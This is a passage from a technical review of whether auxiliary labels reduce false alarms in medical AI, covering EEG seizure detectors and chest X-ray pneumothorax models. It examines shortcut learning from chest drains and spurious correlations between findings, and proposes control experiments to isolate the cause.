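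The figures for false alarms per 24 hours avoid this problem because they compare the models at the same recall. Saab and colleagues used recalls of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and at each one they counted an alarm as correct if it came within one minute of the true onset, then within five minutes. In all six settings, the 26-label model raised roughly half as many false alarms as the binary model. This is the study's strongest evidence that the extra labels reduce false positives. The improvement is smaller than the fourfold drop in FPR, which suggests that part of that drop came from the thresholds.

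The fixed-recall results pool all types of negatives, and the results by attribute depend on thresholds that don't match their description. Readers therefore can't tell from the published numbers whether the 26-label model is better at distinguishing seizures from look-alikes in particular.

Even an FPR of 0.02 is high in practice. A day contains 1,440 one-minute clips, so an FPR of 0.02 means about 29 false alarms per patient per day, compared with 115 at 0.08. *Minimizing artifact-induced false-alarms for seizure detection in wearable EEG devices* (Ingolfsson, Benatti and colleagues, 2024) gives one false alarm a day as the usual limit of what patients will accept from a wearable detector.

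### Wrong labels as a rival explanation

The published version of the study defines a "mislabeled seizure" as a clip that a technician marked as a seizure but the expert readers did not. Saab and colleagues find the high FPR on these clips unsurprising, because the model was trained on technicians' labels and so reproduces their mistakes.

The paper understates how much this matters. Task underspecification concerns different kinds of negatives that share a label, but the training set labelled clips of this kind "seizure". The binary model's worst result, and the 19-point excess that the abstract reports, therefore measure how well the model copied an explicit but wrong label.

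"Mislabeled seizure" was almost certainly not one of the 26 training labels, so direct corrections for these errors probably don't explain the larger model's advantage. The supplement lists 25 text patterns, including the one for seizures, and none of them would pick out a mislabeled seizure. Identifying such clips also takes an expert reading, and the patients with expert readings were not in the training set.

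The auxiliary labels could still have helped indirectly with wrong seizure labels. If about 63% of the training positives were wrong, as the 2020 estimate implies, a binary network that saw each of them 160 times could easily have memorised the errors. Having to predict 25 other attributes with nearly the same number of parameters may have left the 26-label network less capacity to memorise them. This would improve the detector's ranking of all kinds of clip, which fits the reported pattern better than an improvement specific to look-alikes would. No run in the study tests this hypothesis.

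But wrong labels can't fully explain why detectors confuse artifacts with seizures. In *Patient-independent seizure detection via expert-labeled EEG* (Chung, 2026), a detector developed with expert labels still raised false alarms, including on rhythmic chewing and strong muscle activity.

The binary baseline may also have been weak. In the 2020 study, Saab and colleagues trained separate binary models for children and adults and reported AUROCs of 93 and 94 on 60-second clips, averaged over five runs. The later binary model reached only 82.9 and 89.4, and even the 26-label model reached only 91.2 and 92.7. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the earlier test sets had about 250 clips each and a different mix of cases. But the older models were trained on roughly 25,000 and 33,000 clips, split evenly between seizures and other activity, and it's unclear how a binary model trained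 with that balance, or separately by age, would do on the later test set. The 2020 models transferred poorly between ages. On 60-second clips, a model trained on adults scored 14 points lower on children than the model trained on children.

### Was it a multilabel model?

Saab and colleagues call the larger network multilabel, but in their methods section they describe a softmax over 26 classes, which makes the probabilities sum to one. If that description is accurate, they tested mutually exclusive classes, and for clips with a single label the loss would split as it does for Pirovano and colleagues. They don't explain in the methods section how a softmax would handle a clip with notes for both a spike and a seizure.

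The count of 26 is consistent with this reading. The supplement has 25 patterns, which leaves one output for clips without any note, just as the binary model has one output for seizure and one for non-seizure. The authors may instead have described an ordinary multilabel network loosely. Their published code could probably settle the question.

The sampling is also ambiguous. The methods section mentions the 25-to-1 bias for "positively labeled clips" but does not specify whether a clip with any label counts as positive in the 26-label model. If it does, that model was trained on spikes, slowing and movement far more often than the binary model was. This would be a serious confound, because training a network on more of its hardest negatives can reduce false positives without adding any new outputs.

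### Which labels helped

Saab and colleagues trained two intermediate models, one with labels for seizures, spikes and slowing, and another with what they call the abnormal attributes.

| AUROC | All clips | Children | Generalized spike-and-wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures only | 85.6 | 82.9 | 85.5 |
| Seizures, spikes and slowing | 88.4 | 87.8 | 73.7 |
| Seizures and "abnormal" attributes | 91.4 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
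| All 26 labels | 91.5 | 91.2 | 90.0 |

The "abnormal" set did about as well as the full set, so the nine labels it left out added almost nothing. Those labels included drowsiness, sleep, open eyes and heartbeat artifacts. The team concludes that labels for abnormalities matter most. But going by the patterns in the supplement, about half of the 15 labels that remained besides seizure aren't abnormalities. These include "awake", "quiet", movement, hyperventilation, flashing-light stimulation and the normal resting rhythm at the back of the head. No run used the normal labels alone, so the result doesn't show that the abnormality labels produced the gain.

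Spikes and slowing are the labels most relevant to seizures, yet they account for only 2.8 of the 5.9 points. If the benefit came mainly from naming the look-alikes, one might expect these two labels to account for more of it. But spikes are rare in the notes, and the larger set also contains discharges, bursts, asymmetries and unknown abnormalities, which could be look-alikes too.

The strangest result is the score of 73.7 for generalized spike-and-wave seizures, nearly 12 points below the binary model. These seizures contain repeated spikes, so a "spike" class that competes with "seizure" in a softmax could plausibly draw probability away from them. But the full model also has a spike class, and it scored 90.0. The test data contain at most 53 such seizures, and the 95% confidence interval for the low score runs from about 66 to 81, so it may have been a bad training run. Either way, adding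 a closely related label can coincide with a large loss on one subgroup while the overall score improves.

### Later seizure detectors

No direct replication appears to exist. One would need recordings with labels for both seizures and events that resemble them, and Ingolfsson and colleagues note that public datasets of this kind are scarce. Researchers sometimes discard the finer labels they have. *Hybrid Deep Learning Model for epileptic seizure classification by using 1D-CNN* (2025) merged four kinds of non-seizure recording, including recordings from tumour areas and from healthy people with their eyes closed, into a single negative class. Hassan, Zhao and colleagues write in *MR-EEGWaveNet* (2025) that recent detectors were still bad at distinguishing artifacts from seizures.

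In the closest later experiment, *Towards Unified Multi-task EEG Analysis with Low-Rank Adaptation*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one network on six EEG datasets at once. One dataset had seizure labels, another labeled EEGs as normal or abnormal, and a third had labels for spikes, two kinds of periodic discharge, eye movements, artifacts and background. The other three concerned sleep, emotion and imagined movement. Two of the first three supplied the type of label that Saab and colleagues recommend.

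Seizure detection did not improve when all six tasks shared the network and had separate outputs. AUROC was 0.891, compared with 0.899 for the same network trained on seizures alone, and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on seizures and non-seizures) fell from 0.823 to 0.752. Dai and colleagues attribute the poor results of joint training to tasks that pull the shared parameters in different directions.

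They then froze the network and added small trainable adapters. An adapter changes a layer's weights from W to W + BA, where A and B are thin matrices with few parameters. The seizure AUROC rose to 0.966 with a separate A and B for each task, and to 0.976 with a common A and a separate B. In the first version, the tasks had no trainable parameters in common, so labels for spikes and artifacts could not affect the seizure score. A seizure-only adapter of the same design had scored 0.911, so something else, such as the training schedule or chance, produced the 5.5-point difference, which is almost as large as the gain in the Stanford study. Large swings are likely because the test set consisted of only two of the 23 cases in CHB-MIT, a public database of children's EEGs. Sharing A may have added about one point, the difference between the two versions with separate Bs.

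*EEGMamba* (2024) reports joint training on eight datasets. AUROC for seizures was 0.908 with joint training and 0.914 with a simpler single-task version on one dataset, and 0.913 and 0.908 respectively on another. Both differences are well within the variation between test folds. This is weak evidence against auxiliary labels, because the other tasks were again sleep staging, emotion and imagined movement. In both studies, the labels for different tasks also came from separate recordings, so unlike the Stanford network, no network was trained on a clip with the combined label "spike, but not a seizure".

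Artifact labels do seem to help when developers use them more directly. Ingolfsson and colleagues trained a separate artifact detector to filter out artifacts before they reached a seizure detector. False alarms fell from 22.9 to 1.0 per hour. This shows that artifacts caused most of that detector's false alarms and that a filter trained on artifact labels can prevent them. The study didn't test whether a shared network would learn to do the same, and such a filter may discard seizures that occur during movement.

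Jing, Shafi and colleagues (2023) built a classifier for seizures and several seizure-like patterns. Saab and colleagues describe it as matching or exceeding most experts, but its labels came from 20 specialists, so its success can't be attributed to the finer classes alone.

Researchers have also begun to report errors by type of negative. *MCLF* compares six networks on clips of artifacts, eye movements and ordinary background. The best one raised false alarms on 1.9% of the artifact clips, 0.3% of the eye-movement clips and 3.5% of the background clips. All six had their highest rate on background, so artifacts aren't always the hardest negatives. The best network's rate on artifacts was also less than half that of the next-best network (4.2%), so network design can affect false alarms as much as finer labels are supposed to.

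### Runs that would isolate the cause

Several of the open questions would take little work for anyone with access to the Stanford data:

- **Equal recall.** Compare the two existing models' FPR on spikes, slowing, movement and unannotated clips, with both thresholds set to detect the same share of seizures. This requires no new training, and it would show whether the look-alikes gained more than other negatives.
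- **Separate outputs.** Train one model with a softmax and another with an independent probability for each label. If only the softmax version improves, competition between classes is responsible, and the result says little about multilabel training.
- **Irrelevant labels.** Train on seizures plus labels such as "awake", "eyes closed" and "tapping", then on the real labels randomly reassigned to other clips. A gain from either would point to a general regularising effect.
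- **Cleaner seizure labels.** Have experts correct the seizure labels for part of the training set and repeat the comparison there. If the advantage of 26 labels disappears, they were mainly compensating for errors in the notes.
- **Repeat runs and another hospital.** Use several seeds, and test on recordings from elsewhere. The 2020 study found that a model trained on data from Temple University Hospital scored 24 AUROC points below the Stanford model on Stanford's own test set. Saab and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other hospitals or devices. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a framework for auditing seizure detectors under changes in noise and recording conditions, includes false positives per 24 hours among its measures.

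The most informative control would be a binary model trained on the same clips as the 26-label model, equally often, with spikes and artifacts oversampled but labelled only "not a seizure". A similar approach has worked for spike detection. *Expert-Level Detection of Epilepsy Markers in EEG on Short and Long Timescales* (2025) describes a detector that its developers improved with hard negatives, meaning negatives that a model tends to get wrong, and Li (2025) reports that the detector's false positives fell to an average of nine an hour. If a binary seizure detector trained this way matched the 26-label model, training on more look-alikes would have been enough, without separate labels for them. If it did much worse on look-alikes at the same recall, the case for labelling them separately would be much stronger than it is now.

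## Chest X-ray models trained on more than a hundred findings

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and can be life-threatening. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so many X-rays that show a pneumothorax also show a drain. A model can classify most of these X-rays correctly by recognising the drain, without learning to recognise the air.

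Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this shortcut in a public model trained on CXR-14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 findings, which do not include drains. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. After the radiologist sorted the test cases by whether a drain was present, AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall.

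About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain. This doesn't quite fit the other figures, because 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 is 0.91, not 0.87. Perhaps the team didn't compare both groups with the same negatives. Either way, the model did much worse on patients without a drain, who most need a detector because patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated.

The shortcut may not explain the whole gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a drain is easy to see, while small untreated pneumothoraces are so subtle that radiologists often miss them. Even a model that didn't rely on drains might therefore do worse on the untreated cases.

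### False alarms caused by the drain

A model that relies on drains should also raise false alarms when the air has gone but the drain is still in place. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues don't report an FPR for these X-rays, which are the look-alikes in this task. They report that 90% of the model's alarms were correct on X-rays with a drain, against 60% on those without. This doesn't show that drains caused few false alarms, because pneumothorax is much more common in patients with drains, so even a model that only looked for drains would often be right.

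Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, labelled chest tubes in negatives as well as positives. Their test set had 760 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 2,302 without, and 293 of the negatives showed a tube. They found that AUROC fell as the share of negatives with tubes rose. Two models trained only on public data were so biased towards tubes that in some subgroups they could not distinguish positives from negatives at all. (The bias was smaller in a model whose training images included outlines of the pneumothorax.)

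One of those two models learned to detect several abnormalities at once from 297,541 images, and the model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined was trained on a dataset with 14 findings. Extra labels alone therefore don't prevent the shortcut. If they do help, one of them probably has to be a label for the drain.

### Should developers label every subclass in advance?

The radiologist's review is an example of what Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call error auditing. It takes relatively little work, and the auditor doesn't need to guess beforehand which subgroups matter. But the auditor has to notice the pattern, which is hard when a subgroup is rare.

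Another method, algorithmic measurement, uses software to look for groups with high error rates. The team applied a standard clustering algorithm to the model's internal features for the pneumothorax cases. Drains appeared in 84% of cases in a cluster with few errors and 17% in a cluster with many, so the clusters would have helped a reviewer find the problem. Clustering was much less useful on a set of bone X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The model's AUROC on that set was 0.98 for metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, but the clusters barely separated either group from the rest.

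The remaining method is schema completion, in which experts list the important subclasses in advance and label them in the test set. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues demonstrated it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 20 broad classes, each divided into five subclasses. They trained a network on the broad classes alone, and its accuracy was sometimes more than 30 points lower on the worst subclass than on the broad class. When they removed three-quarters of the dolphins from training, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell from 69% to 65%.

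They see advantages in agreeing on subclasses beforehand. A professional body could set a standard list, which would make results easier to compare and could guide developers. They also expect training on labels for every important variant to improve performance on those variants.

Their objections are mostly practical. Labelling everything is slow and may be impossible, a new treatment or disease can make the list obsolete, and experts can only list what they think of. A list of diseases, for example, would leave out the drain because it isn't a disease.

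### Pneumothorax detection with 124 labels

The Australian company Annalise.ai sells a model that detects 124 findings, including drains. According to Imaging Technology News (2021), its developers trained it on 821,681 images from 284,649 patients. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested whether the model could still detect a pneumothorax without the features that usually accompany it.

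They used 2,568 X-ray studies, each with one or more images of the same patient. Of these, 57% came from a private Australian radiology practice and 43% from MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset. The software could not process 11 studies, which left 2,557. Three chest radiologists labelled each study, with access to the patient's earlier and later images, reports and any CT scans.

The team calculated AUROC separately for simple pneumothorax and for tension pneumothorax, in which the air pushes the centre of the chest towards the other side. They then repeated the calculation on patients without a drain, without fractures or removed ribs, without subcutaneous emphysema (air under the skin), and on patients who were not upright.

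| | Simple: cases | Simple: AUROC | Tension: cases | Tension: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 166 | 0.981 | 49 | 0.997 |
| No drain | 65 | 0.986 | 39 | 0.998 |
| No fractures or removed ribs | 130 | 0.979 | 45 | 0.997 |
| No subcutaneous emphysema | 96 | 0.983 | 44 | 0.998 |
| Not upright | 64 | 0.968 | 19 | 0.995 |

Seah and colleagues had decided that a subgroup would pass if the confidence interval for its drop in AUROC from the overall figure did not extend beyond 0.05. That is lenient for a model this accurate, because an AUROC of 0.931 would mean more than three times as many ranking errors as one of 0.981. But the results were well inside the margin. Even for simple pneumothorax in patients who were not upright, the upper limit of the interval was 0.030.

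The model doesn't need a drain to recognise a pneumothorax. Seah and colleagues credit its comprehensive labels for this, but their evidence is circumstantial. Performance fell most for posture, the only one of the four features that the 124 labels did not cover. They acknowledge that this could instead be because a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient is lying down. The drop was only 0.013, and its confidence interval included zero.

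### The X-rays missing from the subgroup results

Each subgroup defined by a missing feature excludes that feature from both the positives and the negatives. The "no drain" result compares untreated pneumothoraces with other X-rays that have no drain, so it can't show whether a drain causes false positives. A model could recognise the air in a pneumothorax well and still raise its score whenever it detects a drain.

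The test set contained the X-rays needed to check this. Subtracting the "no drain" studies from the total leaves 280 with a drain. Of these, 101 had a simple pneumothorax and 179 did not, and at most ten of the 179 had a tension pneumothorax. In this test set, labeling every X-ray with a drain as a simple pneumothorax would catch 61% of those cases, with an FPR of 7.5% and an AUROC of 0.77.

The published averages are little help in judging how the model performs on these 179 studies. Overall AUROC compares each of the 166 simple pneumothoraces with each of the 2,391 other studies, which makes 396,906 pairs. Only 11,635 of them, or 3%, pair an untreated pneumothorax with a study that has a drain but no simple pneumothorax. If the model ranked every drained pneumothorax correctly, it could get nearly half of those 11,635 pairs wrong and still match both published figures, 0.981 overall and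 0.986 without drains. The model probably does much better than this extreme case, but Seah and colleagues could have reported the actual figure from data they already had.

As with spikes and seizures, adding a label for drains doesn't stop the pneumothorax score from depending on them. Editing X-rays to add or remove only the drain could show how much it affects that score.

### Named devices with weak subclasses

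In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023) ran a later version of the model on the same 2,568 studies. They tested how well it detected breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central venous catheters (lines that deliver drugs into a large vein near the heart), and whether it could identify misplaced ones.

Detection AUROC was above 0.99 for each type of device. Judging position was harder, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.91 among patients who had the device. Tang and colleagues left out patients without the device because those cases are easy to classify as not misplaced and would have inflated the score.

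The model has a single output that covers "unsatisfactory" catheters of every type. When Tang and colleagues separated the types, the results were weakest for peripherally inserted catheters, which enter through the arm.

| Catheter | Badly placed | Missed | False alarms among the others | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jugular | 32 | 7 (22%) | 35 of 211 (17%) | 0.87 |
| Subclavian | 16 | 4 (25%) | 18 of 105 (17%) | 0.89 |
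| Dialysis | 6 | 1 (17%) | 10 of 34 (29%) | 0.90 |
| Peripherally inserted | 23 | 9 (39%) | 19 of 117 (16%) | 0.79 |

Tang and colleagues suggest that these catheters are thinner, and that the model had seen few with tips far from the heart. There were only 23 badly placed examples, and the confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.66 to 0.89, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it is another case of hidden stratification within a class that the developers had named.

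The false alarms are more relevant to look-alikes, because a well-placed catheter closely resembles a badly placed one. The developers gave the model separate outputs for "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory" positions, but it still raised false alarms on about one in six of the catheters with no position problem. It might have raised more without the "satisfactory" label, but Tang and colleagues did not test a model without it.

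They also describe ten badly placed breathing tubes that the model missed. All ten patients had another device in the esophagus, usually a feeding tube, and the authors suspect that it interfered. If they are right, the model failed even though it had a label for feeding tubes. But patients on breathing tubes commonly have feeding tubes too. If nine in ten did, all ten patients would have one by chance about a third of the time.

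### What the missing binary model leaves open

Neither team trained a binary model on the same images, so the high AUROC on untreated pneumothoraces could come from the 124 labels, the large training set, accurate pneumothorax labels or the network's design. Saab and colleagues did make that comparison in their seizure study, though that study had other problems. Tang and colleagues mention that the software also includes a network that outlines findings, which might also have contributed. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have detected pneumothorax so well that it had little need for shortcuts.

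Comparing its 0.986 with the 0.77 from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doesn't show whether the extra labels helped, because the models differ in almost every way and were tested on different images. A fair experiment would be to train three networks on the same images, one with labels for pneumothorax alone, one with labels for pneumothorax and drains, and one with labels for all 124 findings, and then compare their false positives on X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax.

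Annalise.ai also had a large role in both studies. It funded the pneumothorax study, and nine of that study's 11 authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it. Seven of those nine were also among the tube study's nine authors. Oakden-Rayner, one of the other two authors of the pneumothorax study, declared no competing interests. The company had an interest in showing that comprehensive labels solve the problem, though this doesn't make the measurements wrong.

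Both were retrospective case-control studies, in which the researchers chose cases to include a wide range of findings. Some test images came from the same sources as the training images, though from different patients. AUROC depends on which negatives the researchers include but not on how common the disease is, and a hospital can't use it to predict how many alarms will be false.

*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested a different company's seven-finding model on 940 patients, 21 of whom had a visible pneumothorax. The model found 19 of them and had a specificity of 98%, but it raised 21 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms were wrong. If pneumothorax had been as common as it was in the Annalise.ai test set, only about a quarter of the alarms would have been wrong at the same error rates.

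### Tests outside the company

The Annalise.ai pneumothorax detector has also done fairly well at hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses* reports that, in a test on nearly 1,000 patients at four US hospitals, the detector identified simple pneumothorax with 94% sensitivity and 92% specificity. It therefore raised false alarms on 8% of negatives, but the article doesn't report how many of those patients had a drain.

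*Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools* (2023), a Danish comparison of four products, comes closer to a test on look-alikes because it reports specificity separately for X-rays with few findings and with many. Diagnostic Imaging lists the Annalise.ai model among the four. For pneumothorax, specificity was 99–100% on X-rays with at most one finding and 96–99% on those with four or more. For airspace disease, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it fell from 85–96% to 27–69%. Even the product with the highest specificity therefore raised false alarms on nearly a third of the X-rays that had four or more findings but no airspace disease.

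More recent comparisons give little information about the value of extra labels. *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* (Carey, 2025) reports that nine products ranged from 79.5% to 93.9% accuracy on 394 X-rays, but it doesn't name the vendors. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of seven products, including a newer version of the Annalise.ai model, on 5,235 patients. Specificity for lung cancer ranged from 58.9% to 98.4%, but Hall doesn't give the figure for each product.

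The most useful recent evidence comes from *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026), which tested Fujifilm's CXR-AID, a product that looks only for nodules, consolidation and pneumothorax. The study used CT scans as the reference standard and counted each side of the chest separately. The software detected 34 of 50 pneumothoraces with a chest tube (68%) and 42 of 64 without one (66%). It missed about a third of cases in both groups, so a model doesn't seem to need a hundred outputs to detect pneumothorax about as well without a tube as with one. However, Fujifilm may have used other labels or outlines in training.

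CXR-AID also raised false alarms on 19 of the 340 sides without a pneumothorax. Nakamura and colleagues attribute ten to skin folds, which can look like the edge of a collapsed lung, and only two to external medical devices. A developer labeling look-alikes would therefore need a label for skin folds, which are neither a disease nor a treatment.

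## The opposing view: extra labels can add shortcuts

A label for drains or skin folds reduces false positives only if the network learns to ignore those features or to treat them as evidence against the target, but often they are evidence for it. A patient with a chest drain is much more likely to have a pneumothorax. Many other findings on chest X-rays also tend to occur together, because very sick patients often have several things wrong at once. A network that recognises one finding can use it to predict another, which improves its average score but causes false alarms on patients who have only one of the two.

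### Two findings that usually occur together

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 training X-rays labelled for pneumonia and for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Of these, 450 have both conditions, 450 have neither, 50 have only pneumonia, and 50 have only an effusion. An effusion is always easy to see, but the visible sign of pneumonia is less reliable. It appears in 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without, whether or not there is an effusion.

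A model could predict pneumonia from either feature:

| | Accuracy in training | FPR in training | FPR on effusions without pneumonia | Accuracy where the findings are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the pneumonia sign | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Follow the effusion | 90% | 10% | 100% | 50% |

Predicting pneumonia whenever there is an effusion gives better accuracy and half the overall false positive rate, but it gives a false positive for every patient who has an effusion without pneumonia. At a hospital where half the patients have pneumonia and effusions are unrelated to it, this rule is no more accurate than chance.

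A model that uses both features still has this problem. Among training X-rays with an effusion but no pneumonia sign, 90 have pneumonia and 40 do not, so the best estimate of the probability of pneumonia is 69%. Among those with the sign but no effusion, the best estimate is 31%. At a threshold of 50%, the ideal model for this training set makes the same decisions as one that uses only the effusion.

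But this calculation doesn't depend on having a label for effusions. A network trained only on pneumonia labels would also gain from using effusions, because its average cross-entropy loss could fall from 0.50 with the pneumonia sign alone to 0.25 with both features. To blame the extra label, one has to show that training a network to identify effusions makes it more likely to use them as a shortcut.

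### Why joint training might be more exposed

Hu and colleagues argue that extra labels can add shortcuts. They define a label-label confounder as a common cause that makes the labels of two tasks correlate, as severe illness might do for pneumonia and effusion. In a simple model with two tasks, they prove that such a confounder leads the best classifier for one task to put weight on features that matter only for the other.

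They also argue that joint training increases the risk, because the shared layers must encode features for every task. In the example, a pneumonia-only network would have to learn to detect effusions from a label that agrees with them 90% of the time. A joint network is trained on effusions directly, so its pneumonia output only needs to put some weight on that existing feature.

This is plausible, but it is a claim about how easily a network learns the shortcut, which a proof about the best classifier can't establish. The added risk should also depend on the finding. A network can easily discover an obvious effusion without a label for it, so the label may add little risk. Labeling a subtle finding that a pneumonia-only network would have missed is more worrying.

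One of their experiments uses Multi-MNIST, a set of images that each contain two handwritten digits. One task is to name the left digit and the other is to name the right. They split the data so that no pair of digits in the training set appears in the test set, so a network that uses the right digit as a clue to the left will be misled. They report that networks trained jointly on both tasks are prone to picking up this kind of clue. The test is harsh because the training associations disappear altogether rather than just weakening.

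Their remedy divides the shared network into modules and learns which modules each task should use. It adds one penalty when modules encode overlapping information and another when a task relies on a module whose usefulness varies between parts of the data.

Suppose half of all patients have pneumonia at each of two hospitals, but among patients with an effusion the share is 95% at the first and 80% at the second. An effusion then multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 19 at the first hospital and by 4 at the second. The pneumonia sign multiplies the odds by 4 at both, so a penalty on variation between hospitals would favour the sign. If effusions were equally informative at every hospital, the penalty would not discourage the classifier from relying on them.

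The method outperformed ordinary joint training by an average of 5.5% on five benchmarks: Multi-MNIST, a set of film ratings, and three collections of indoor or street scenes. None of these resembles the task of detecting a rare disease among conditions that look similar.

In the same results, single-task networks did worse than plain joint training on three of the five benchmarks, so sharing layers often helped, even on data chosen to study its dangers. The paper also seems to contain a labelling error, because one table's two-task results for a dataset called Multi-SEM are identical to the Multi-MNIST results elsewhere.

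### Finding the tasks that could mislead each other

Chai, Lu and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Multi-Task Learning*, agree that shared layers make each task's predictor more likely to rely on spurious features. They object that methods based on robustness to unknown shifts lack theoretical guarantees and can be sensitive to how developers construct the shifts. Their method first identifies which tasks are spuriously correlated.

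To do this, they resample the data to make one class of a task more or less common, then check whether the correlation between two tasks' labels changes. In the pneumonia example, the correlation coefficient is 0.80, and randomly discarding four-fifths of the X-rays with pneumonia lowers it to 0.70. The coefficient would stay at 0 for unrelated labels and at 1 for identical ones, so a change indicates that the labels are partly associated.

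The calculation can identify tasks that might serve as shortcuts, but it doesn't show why the tasks are associated. The coefficients would be the same if pneumonia had directly caused the effusions, so a doctor would still have to judge whether the association is legitimate evidence.

Chai and colleagues then fine-tune each task's predictor adversarially, so that it learns to disregard information associated with the spurious tasks on its list. The shared layers don't change, so this takes little extra computation. They tested the method on six benchmarks, including one where cats and dogs correlate with indoor or outdoor scenes in the training photographs but not in the test photographs.

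The results on street scenes are especially relevant because they include single-task networks. One task was to identify the object at each pixel, and the other was to estimate depth. Foreground objects tended to be close to the camera in training but were spread evenly across depths in testing. Compared with plain joint training, the single-task networks did 2.1% better at identifying objects and 2.6% better at estimating depth. The method from Hu and colleagues gained 4.2% and 2.3%, and the new method gained 6.4% and 5.2%.

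Joint training can therefore do harm when a correlation between tasks changes. But fine-tuning only the predictors more than offset that harm, so the shared features were useful, and the problem was largely how each predictor used them. This fix also requires labels for the correlated task, because a predictor can't learn to ignore information about effusions without labels that identify them.

### Adding one disease to a normal X-ray

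Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) later looked for similar shortcuts in medical models. In *RoentMod*, they built an editor that adds a chosen finding to a real X-ray, then measured how existing models responded. If adding a lung mass raises a model's score for hernia, the model is probably basing that score on something other than the hernia.

The editor takes an X-ray and a short prompt, such as "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). It compresses the image, adds random noise, and removes the noise in steps guided by the prompt. The part that removes noise comes from RoentGen, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on MIMIC-CXR, and needed no further training. The strength setting determines how much noise the editor adds and therefore how far it can alter the original. The guidance scale determines how closely it follows the prompt. The paper gives the guidance scale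 as 0.4 and the strength as 4, but these must be swapped, because strength can't exceed 1.

A radiologist and a radiology resident checked 800 edited images, made by applying eight prompts to each of 100 normal X-rays. They didn't know the prompts. They judged 745 of the images (93%) realistic. The requested finding was visible in 89% to 99% of the images for six of the prompts:

- cardiomegaly, 92%
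- edema (fluid in the lungs), 97%
- pleural effusion, 93%
- pneumonia, 89%
- hernia, 99%
- lung mass, 99%

Emphysema and lung nodules appeared in only 76% and 70% of the images meant to show them, so the team dropped both.

This reader study had no real images for comparison, and the team added a second study that mixed edited X-rays with real follow-up scans. The readers judged 487 of 504 edited images (97%) realistic. They agreed with each other fairly well on most findings, but less well on edema, emphysema and real cases of pneumonia.

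The team also compared the images numerically. Edited X-rays were closer to their originals than to other patients' X-rays. The network used to measure similarity determined whether they were also closer to the originals than a real later X-ray of the same patient was.

### How four existing models responded

Cooke and colleagues tested two networks from the TorchXRayVision library and two foundation models (large models trained for use on many tasks). For each edited image, they converted the model's scores to percentiles across the whole dataset, then took the median change from the original X-ray. All four models changed their scores for findings that were not requested in the prompt.

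- **TorchXRayVision, trained on several datasets.** Scores for every finding rose strongly when the editor added a mass, an effusion, cardiomegaly or edema.
- **TorchXRayVision, trained on CXR-14 alone.** The rises were smaller.
- **ElixrB, from Google.** This model had strong rises for all the findings. Its scores for pneumonia and edema rose the most, by 58 to 75 percentile points.
- **Ark+.** This model had the smallest rises overall, but adding a lung mass raised its other scores by 20 to 58 points.

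Both foundation models also tended to detect edema whatever the editor had added.

The two TorchXRayVision models have the same network design, and the difference between them may come from pooling data from different hospitals. The preprint *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in its samples, cardiomegaly appears in 2.4% of CXR-14 scans and 21.1% of MIMIC-CXR scans. For edema the figures are 0.4% and 7.1%, and for pneumonia 0.9% and 19.8%. A network trained on both datasets could lower its loss by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from and adjusting all three scores together. The hospital would then be a label-label confounder, though no one has tested whether this explains the difference between the models.

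A normal X-ray can rise sharply in percentile without becoming a false positive. Suppose the threshold for edema flags 7.1% of MIMIC-CXR scans, matching the share that has edema. An X-ray would then have to reach about the 93rd percentile to be flagged, so a normal one that rose 70 points, from the 20th percentile to the 90th, would still be classified as negative. For a rarer finding, a threshold set the same way would be even higher. The test therefore shows which features affect a score, but it doesn't measure the false positive rate.

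### What else could have raised the scores

The editor often added findings that were not in the prompt. Cardiomegaly appeared in 92% of the images meant to show edema and in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings. Edema appeared in 46% of the images meant to show cardiomegaly. Before the stress test, the team removed images that the readers had found unrealistic or that contained an unintended finding outside the eight in the study. Cardiomegaly was one of the eight, so this filter would have left the extra cardiomegaly in place.

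Some of the apparent shortcuts are therefore correct answers. When an image prompted for edema also has an enlarged heart, its cardiomegaly score should rise. Taking the median doesn't necessarily solve this, even when fewer than half the images are affected. Suppose 45% of the images prompted for a mass also have an enlarged heart, and each of their cardiomegaly scores rises more than any score in the other 55%. The median change for the whole set would then be at about the 91st percentile of changes among the unaffected images, well above their typical change.

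If an edit meant to add an effusion also enlarges the heart, a rise in the hernia score is still wrong, so these unintended changes don't account for all the results. But they can mislead researchers about the cause, because the model may be responding to the effusion, the enlarged heart, or both.

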